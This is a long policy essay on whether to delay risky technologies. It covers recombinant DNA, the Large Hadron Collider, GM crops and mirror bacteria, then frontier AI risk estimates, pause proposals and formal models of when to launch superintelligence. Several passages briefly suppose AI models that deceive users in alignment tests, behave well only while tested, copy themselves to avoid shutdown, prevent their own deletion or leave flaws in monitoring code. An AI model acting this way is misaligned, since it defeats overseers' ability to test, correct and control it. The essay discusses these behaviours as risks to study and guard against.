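The arguments would not have justified stricter limits on most of the technologies in the objection. Delaying smallpox vaccination would have left more people to die of the disease. Electricity could have been withdrawn, at least at the start. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York served fewer than a hundred customers in 1882, and engineers improved fuses and insulation as they found faults. The internet is a harder case, since nobody could withdraw it now. But its worst effects on politics and crime depend on billions of people using it, so studying a network of a few universities for another decade would have revealed little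 about them.

### Four cases

Scientists have faced the same four questions in several real decisions, with quite different answers.

| Case | Uncertainty matters? | Delay informative? | Hard to withdraw? | Waiting cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, for a short pause |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Disputed | Hardly | No | No |
| Genetically modified crops | For some crops | Yes, for a time | Depends on the crop | Depends on the crop |
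| Mirror-image bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different organisms. They were especially worried about putting genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could infect people or spread outside the laboratory. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 recommended resuming most of the work under safety rules matched to the estimated danger.

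The pause produced few measurements, and its main benefit was time to design precautions, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Evidence about the danger came from experiments that did not require the risky work. British researchers reported in 1975 that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived only a few days in the human gut. In 1979 American researchers found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By then the US government had begun to relax its rules.

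The pause in recombinant DNA research did little harm. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982, and until then most people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle. A ten-year pause would have been much harder to defend, because the technique soon led to medicines that had no good substitute.

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes or other exotic objects that could destroy the Earth. Physicists who reviewed its safety replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. They estimated that these collisions already amounted to about 100,000 collider programmes. Critics pointed out that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly off into space, whereas some made in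 the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered that dense stars would have trapped the fast ones too, and that such stars still exist.

Some ambiguity remained, because the argument might contain a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues argued that when scientists calculate a minuscule risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be the larger concern. Suppose the remaining risk was one in a billion. With 6.7 billion people alive, that is about seven expected deaths, or a loss of roughly $95 million at the US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, leaving out future generations. At one in ten million, the loss would be $9.5 billion. The laboratory's budget was around a billion Swiss francs a year, so it could matter which probability was used.

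But a delay would have done little to settle the question. The reassuring evidence came from stars and cosmic rays that physicists could already observe, and checking the argument took months rather than decades. An accident soon after the start shut the collider down for 14 months, and physicists restarted it with the same safety case. The operators could also switch it off at any time, so starting it did not commit them to keep running it. The possible harm was irreparable, but that only made the potential loss larger.

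The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The open questions were whether the crops would cause allergies, harm wildlife or pass their genes to wild plants. Europe learned a good deal during these years, partly because farmers in North and South America were growing the crops on tens of millions of hectares. A regulator can learn by waiting while other countries use a technology, but much of the evidence on these crops would not exist if every country had waited.

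Europe also ran its own trials. British researchers compared genetically modified and conventional varieties in more than 200 fields. Fields of herbicide-resistant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects, while fields of resistant maize had more. The weedkillers farmers used with each crop caused these differences, so a rule about weedkillers would have addressed them more directly than a rule about genes.

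Whether farmers can withdraw a genetically modified crop depends on the plant. Maize can't survive for long without people to sow it. But in 2003 pollen and seed from a trial of herbicide-resistant grass in Oregon blew out of the test fields, and nobody has managed to eradicate the plants that grew from them. The harm from waiting varies as much. European shoppers lost little by going without modified maize. But scientists announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000, and the Philippines first approved it for farming in 2021. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India alone. That figure overstates the effect of regulation, because the first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient to help much.

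A single limit for all genetically modified crops therefore makes little sense. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that eating the approved crops was riskier than eating conventional ones, so regulators had little more to learn about that question by waiting. Yet 20 years after the pause ended, European farmers were still growing only one modified crop commercially. Uncertainty may not fully explain this. Sunstein says that European farmers invoked precaution to keep out American competitors, and the European Commission said its guidelines were meant partly to prevent disguised protectionism.

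**Mirror-image bacteria.** Most molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) warns that such bacteria could evade immune systems, predators and most medicines, and spread through the environment. It is unclear how well they would grow, because many natural nutrients have the wrong form for them. The journalist Hanks reports that the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 expect that, if the bacteria did spread, viruses designed to attack them would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

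*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Researchers can use that time to learn without making a mirror organism, by testing how immune cells respond to mirror proteins and how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no mirror form.

Waiting would also forgo little at present. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create the bacteria. Their proposed ban is provisional in the Commission's sense, since some of them say in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the work should stop unless compelling evidence shows the risks are acceptable. Gardiner's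 conditions hold as well. A regulator using expected value would also support delay because the benefit forgone is so small, so the case for delay does not depend on ambiguity aversion.

Holding off on mirror bacteria works only if everyone does so, because a single laboratory could make an irreversible choice for the whole world. RAND therefore urges the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and considers secrecy unworkable and destabilising. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug research much cheaper, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell. A ban starting with the ribosome would therefore give up more benefits than a ban on the bacteria alone.

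## Frontier AI: how uncertain the risk is and what delay can teach

Delaying a technology to learn more about its risks makes sense only if the realistic probabilities of harm include some that would justify going ahead and some that would justify refusal. Frontier AI easily meets that condition, because published estimates of the chance that it causes catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 99.99%. It is less clear whether delay would produce evidence about which estimates are more accurate.

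### What people estimate

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean the chance that AI causes human extinction or something nearly as bad. The term became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures from other prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10–20%, and Elon Musk has said up to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

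Geoffrey Irving (2026), in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a research organisation. Others describe the risk without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

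The extremes are much further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some sceptics reject the premises and give no figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* dismisses "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), thinks the real risks lie elsewhere.

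People who volunteer a number in public are not a representative sample. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10%. In the best known, from late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those invited. One group gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and another gave 5% for the same outcome within 100 years. A third group, asked only about cases where people fail to control AI, gave 10%. Those cases are part of what the first group considered, so they cannot be more likely, and the difference shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

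Forecasters with no stake in AI tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which participants exchanged arguments for months. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. In 2023 the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their disagreement over several weeks. They ended almost as far apart as they began. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

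| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Catastrophe from AI | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | Depends on the next 2–10 years | About 50% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
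| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Varies | 5–10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |

### Averaging the estimates

Part of this spread arises because people are estimating different things, not because they disagree. Extinction within ten years and a loss of control by 2100 are different events, and one person could consistently give them different probabilities. Some people also assume that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, while others allow for the chance that they won't.

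The two groups in the 2023 project did answer the same question. If a regulator gives them equal weight, the mean estimate is (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2, or about 10%. Replacing the sceptics' 0.12% with zero would barely change the mean. To get it below 1%, the regulator would have to give the worried group less than 4.4% of the weight.

Forecasters often average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 1.7% here. This works well on many ordinary questions, where each forecaster has part of the evidence. It works poorly if the regulator thinks that only one group has understood the problem. If there is an even chance that the worried group is right, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10%.

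The case for also treating the disagreement as ambiguity depends on whether the regulator has any basis for the weights. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that no data support figures like Hubinger's. According to Axios, Hinton calls such numbers a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling". On this view, the regulator has the same problem as Millner and colleagues had with their 20 estimates of climate sensitivity. It may have even less evidence to use, since climate scientists derived their estimates from physical models and temperature records.

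Many estimates of the risk from frontier AI already include the experts' uncertainty. Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Irving similarly says that a 50% figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects unsettled basic debates. People who say 50% because they cannot tell have already turned their uncertainty into a mean estimate. If a regulator adopts that figure and then tightens the limit because experts are unsure, it counts the same uncertainty twice.

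The maxmin rule handles these estimates badly. A maxmin regulator that considered every published figure would have to act as if the probability of catastrophe were 99.99%. It could exclude figures it found unreasonable, but then its choice of exclusions would determine the decision. Averaging also requires judgement, but it lets a regulator give an implausible estimate a small weight instead of full weight or none.

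### When the mean alone decides

Most of these estimates would justify a strict limit even for a regulator who is not averse to ambiguity. The table spreads some of the estimates evenly over the years they cover and compares the resulting annual risks with the British nuclear industry's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Estimate | Chance of death per year | Multiple of the nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
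| 10% within a decade | 1 in 95 | 105 |
| 5% within a century | 1 in 1,950 | 5 |
| 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,560 | 4 |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.5 |
| 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.16 |

The comparison favors AI, because the nuclear limit concerns the risk to one person and an extinction would kill everyone at once. Even so, the first three estimates are well above the limit. Under the consistency default, a regulator that accepted any of those three would have to require a large reduction in risk, regardless of how confident it was in the estimate.

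AI may bring much larger benefits than a reactor, which would justify a higher risk limit. But expected value still favours caution if a delay reduces the risk enough. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent every death in the world from the day it arrived. About 62 million people, or 0.75% of the population, would then die during a one-year delay. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even ignoring future generations. If the mean estimate of extinction risk is 10%, the delay would have to remove only about a thirteenth of that risk, but if the mean is 0.38%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

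Ambiguity aversion could therefore change the decision mainly when the mean is very small. The superforecasters' figure is about half the nuclear limit, so a regulator who was not averse to ambiguity would accept it. A maxmin regulator who thought the true chance could be up to twice the mean would halve the limit, and the figure would only just pass. With stakes this large, the smooth model can also produce a premium close to that of the maxmin model, as Millner and colleagues found for steep climate damage.

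People can agree on policy without agreeing on how likely harm is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### What a pause in 2023 would have taught

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, but no leading developer paused.

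The letter said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo read this as an argument about learning and wrote in 2026 that, with hindsight, it "seems premature". They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

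The lack of harm only weakly supports their judgment. Suppose someone in 2023 thought that three more years of scaling were equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. Three years without a catastrophe should lower that person's probability of the dangerous case only from 50% to 48.7% (0.95/1.95).

What people learned from scaling better supports the view that the six-month pause would probably have taught researchers little about stronger AI. GPT-4 could not work alone for a day on a software project, so studying it for six more months could not have shown how a system behaves when it works alone for that long. Researchers needed the later models to find out.

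The letter also asked developers to use the six months to agree on shared safety protocols and adopt them. This argument for a pause does not depend on learning how dangerous AI is, and the good outcome so far is little evidence for or against it. The delay could have been worthwhile if the protocols had made later models safer, but nobody knows what the developers would have produced in six months.

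### Evidence that comes too late

Irving argues that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that they cannot expect evidence to settle the basic disagreements before it is too late to change course. Irving expects that people will usually be able to judge models' work and correct their mistakes until models pass human ability, after which models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that nobody may know when such AI is coming until it is too late for countries to respond.

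This is compatible with Koh and Sanguanmoo's view of the past three years. People can learn a great deal from scaling while they can still correct the models, but once they cannot, they can learn almost nothing in time to act on it. Nobody knows at what point they would lose that ability. Developers are like the blindfolded walker in Randall's example, who learns from each safe step only that the cliff edge was not there.

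The 2023 project with worried and sceptical forecasters offers some support for Irving. The organisers looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two groups closer to agreement. The most useful was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasters expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

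If Irving is right, waiting for information has almost no value, and a regulator has to decide using its current mean estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 50%, it should refuse. This supports the pause Irving wants but removes the usual reason for ending one, which is that the information has arrived. Without new information, a pause has to last until AI is safer or people give up on it.

Evidence about a particular model is easier to get. For example, a developer about to release a new model might run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and find that it often deceives its users. The developer could then shelve it and release a better-behaved successor a month later.

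The tests in this example are worth running because a bad result changes what the developer does, and customers wait only a month longer for a new model. But a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, that dangerous models fail a test 60% of the time, and that safe models fail it 5% of the time. A model that fails is then 92% likely to be dangerous, while one that passes is still 30% likely to be. Passing is even weaker evidence of safety if a capable model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Holding back a release also does not remove the risks of having trained the model or of using it inside the company.

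### Delay that buys protection

Delay can also make AI safer, regardless of what it teaches about the size of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, the value of a delay depends on how much protection people can build during it.

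Gan models this for the period between two milestones. At the first, AI fully automates software engineering. At the second, it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. A developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its rate per month, called the hazard, is

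hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. Pausing development removes the danger of advancing but not the danger of running the current model.

The regulator in the model wants to make two promises. The first is that the estimated hazard will not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. This risk ceiling limits the estimated danger itself, whereas an adaptive speed limit caps how far the technology may expand. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Development can therefore take up to 30 months.

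Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from operation alone, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, the developer needs an *S* of ln 57, or about 4.05. Putting all its computing power into safety research would add 0.236 to *S* each month, so reaching that level would take at least 17.2 months (4.05 ÷ 0.236).

That fits within 30 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but nobody has measured its productivity. If each month of research brought less than 57% (17.2/30) of the assumed protection, no plan could keep both promises.

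Gan's plan starts with 12 months in which all computing power goes to safety research. The developer then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over, and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received from the service over five years. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that productivity, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

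These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the year of acceptable delay, and judged that a strict safety regime could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates from it that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan presents the results as consequences of these judgments, not as estimates.

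A lower estimate of the danger would shorten the work considerably. If the full-speed risk were 10%, with the same ceiling and productivity, the hazard would have to fall only about 4.4-fold, which would take at least six months by the same formula. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which leaves the required productivity unchanged.

The model shows two weaknesses of a risk ceiling. First, enforcing it requires an estimate of the monthly hazard. An assessor who shared the sceptics' view would find every AI model far below the ceiling, while one who shared Irving's might find an AI model far above it. Second, a plan that keeps both promises still leaves a risk of 8%, within the range that surveyed researchers give for AI as a whole. The scenario's ceiling is loose because the deadline allows only a year of extra work.

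The ambiguity in the model is about how productive safety research is, and the regulator's promises must hold at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out. If safety research might be almost useless, the regulator cannot promise a ceiling below the final AI model's unprotected hazard. Evidence about which safety methods work is therefore valuable even if it doesn't show how dangerous AI would be without them. At the full assumed productivity, the plan of this kind that sacrifices the least value needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and reduces customers' five-year value by 4.1%.

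Gan also calculates when a delay helps most. A month of waiting saves

(knowledge gained in the month × hazard still to come) − hazard of running the current model for the month

At the start of the full-speed path, with ordinary safety research, this value is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, compared with a total hazard of 1.386 on that path, which corresponds to the 75% risk. The value becomes negative after about 16 months, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the path is left to protect.

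An early pause loses some of its advantage if its lessons soon go out of date. Suppose that by the end of the period safety research is three times as productive as at the start, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. A 12-month pause then works best if it begins in the tenth month. It cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, while an immediate pause cuts it to 30%. If only one of these conditions holds, delaying the pause gains almost nothing. The same reasoning could support Koh and Sanguanmoo's view of the 2023 letter, if safety work on GPT-4 would have been slow and would have applied poorly to later models.

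### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next generation of models because they required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

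Anthropic says the delay is for protection, so the case for it does not depend on learning whether AI is dangerous. The delay also meets part of the standard for such delays, since the company has said what it is working on. Outsiders would need to see the results to judge whether the six weeks made the model safer.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it says this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is much smaller than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

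At Gan's assumed rate of safety progress, stopping development completely for six weeks while ordinary safety research continued would yield enough knowledge to remove about 11% of all later hazard. A three-day postponement would remove less than 1%. The delay could achieve more if Anthropic moved people and computing power from capability research to safety in the meantime.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for new legislation, which an agency could lengthen.

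| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The short wait has a larger effect than the six-week training delay because it applies to every new frontier model and slows research. It also gives evaluators two weeks to find problems before a model helps build its successor.

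Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much safer developers can make AI in a given amount of time. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

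## Frontier AI: which steps cannot be undone and what delay costs

A wait of two weeks or two months protects people only if the developer can still change course afterward, which depends on what it has already done. A developer can delete a trained model in minutes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### From training to loss of control

Most steps in developing frontier AI are partly reversible, but each leaves something behind.

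| Step | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The developer can delete its weights, the numbers that make up the model | Stolen copies, and the knowledge of how to train it |
| Using it inside the company | The developer can stop running it | The code and research it produced, including hidden flaws |
| Offering it through the company's servers | The developer can cut off access | Harm already done, and customers' reliance on the model |
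| Publishing the weights | The developer can stop distributing them | Every downloaded copy |
| Using it to build stronger AI | The developer can delete the successor | Better methods for building AI |
| Losing control of it | Nothing, if the loss is complete | All the consequences |

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the models were available again on July 1. The government could force the withdrawal because customers reached the models through servers that Anthropic controlled.

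Late that October, the French developer Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web. No government could withdraw the model in the same way. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about two terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Running the model requires expensive chips, so a regulator could still make it harder to use, but this will become less effective as chips get cheaper. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

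In the two-period example, suppose one period of use reveals whether the new version is safe. Hosting it first, then publishing it only if it is safe, is worth 0.7. Publishing it immediately, which cannot be undone, is worth 0.4. Hosting first therefore gains 0.3, and immediate publication is better only if open weights bring more than that in extra benefit during the first period, for instance by letting outside researchers study the model. Hosting first brings no such gain for a well-understood model, so the limit on publishing weights should be stricter for a new one.

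Internal use is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A developer can switch a model off, but must then find everything the model changed. If the model wrote part of the software that monitors its successors, any flaws in that software remain after the model is deleted. A capable enough model might also prevent its own deletion, in which case training and internal use are reversible only until the developer loses control of the model.

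Using AI to improve AI can remove later choices even if no accident happens. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that governments can monitor computer chips more easily than research into better algorithms. Each advance in algorithms lets developers do more with the chips outside a government's reach. A government that allows several years of rapid, automated research may therefore find a later pause much harder to enforce.

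### Dependence on AI

A reversible release can become hard to reverse once customers reorganise their work around the model. If hospitals and banks come to rely on it heavily enough, withdrawing it may do more harm than keeping it in service, even if the regulator knows that it is dangerous and still has the legal power to withdraw it.

Anthropic's withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other developers' models in the meantime, so it is weak evidence of whether a government could withdraw all frontier models at once after years of use. To keep such a withdrawal possible, a regulator could require essential services to maintain a way of working without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators.

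Dependence on existing models does not make it more harmful to stop training new ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the supporter of a pause explains that the United States and China would both slow down training while people kept using the AI they already had. Such a pause would mainly mean losing what future models could do.

### What delay costs people alive today

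The loss from delay could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when

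(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97%

If success brought an expectancy of only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Irving's estimate of 50% is below the first limit but above this one, so the decision depends on the size of the medical benefit as well as the danger.

Both calculations compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p* the current chance of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

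*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

The left side is the improvement in the chance of surviving the launch. The right side is the extra chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Rearranging gives the risk at which waiting should end, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the initial risk is *p*₀, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the results for different yearly reductions in the remaining risk.

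| Risk if launched now | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

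With progress of 10% a year, under the formula it is best to launch once the chance of killing everyone falls to 19%. One reason this limit is so loose is that Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average life expectancy, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so most people alive today would survive a delay of a few years. With realistic death rates, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to about ten years, and the risk at launch falls to about 7%.

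Changing other assumptions can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With Bostrom's original death rate and progress of 10% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 15%. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 25%. People who value their next few decades more than an equal number of years in the distant future should be more cautious. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

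The best time to launch also differs from person to person. At the same rate of progress, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year would gain from a launch at any risk below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old facing an initial risk of 20% would do better to wait more than 20 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch.

### When to use the delay

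Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build a system that could become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their research. In a model where progress starts with a burst and then brings diminishing returns, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

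The late pause gives researchers the best evidence, but they must be able to keep and study the system safely. As Gan's model illustrates, a powerful system can be dangerous even while development is paused. If developers could lose control during internal tests, the pause must begin before they build the system, even though safety research would then be slower.

Bostrom also considers a plan that depends on test results instead of a fixed date. In it, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Repeated failures reveal the worst systems, but a single pass hardly distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% one. Tests can shorten a delay as well as lengthen it, if the people in charge would act on either result.

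### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today and leave future generations for later work. This omission matters because extinction would also prevent every later life, whereas a delay mainly harms those who die during it.

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that instead looks at humanity's survival. Its planner waits until another year of safety research would reduce the risk from superintelligence by no more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that background chance is 0.1% a year, the initial risk from superintelligence is 20%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the planner should wait about 29 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. The corresponding figures in Bostrom's simple model are eight months and 19%.

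In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to postpone the analysis of future generations, since policymakers may use the results before he publishes the rest. Häggström also thinks the calculations ignore what people want. Many care about people who are not yet born, and Häggström expects that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's figures do not show that people would accept that risk either.

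Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A majority vote would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone, but it would not remove the conflict between groups, because younger voters could choose a delay that many older people would not survive. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

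### How much extra consumption is worth

Superintelligence could make people richer as well as healthier, but wealth alone justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how many years to run an AI system. The system makes people richer but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The planner should continue as long as

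growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

The right side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra purchase. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, the planner should stop when that ratio reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows.

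| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

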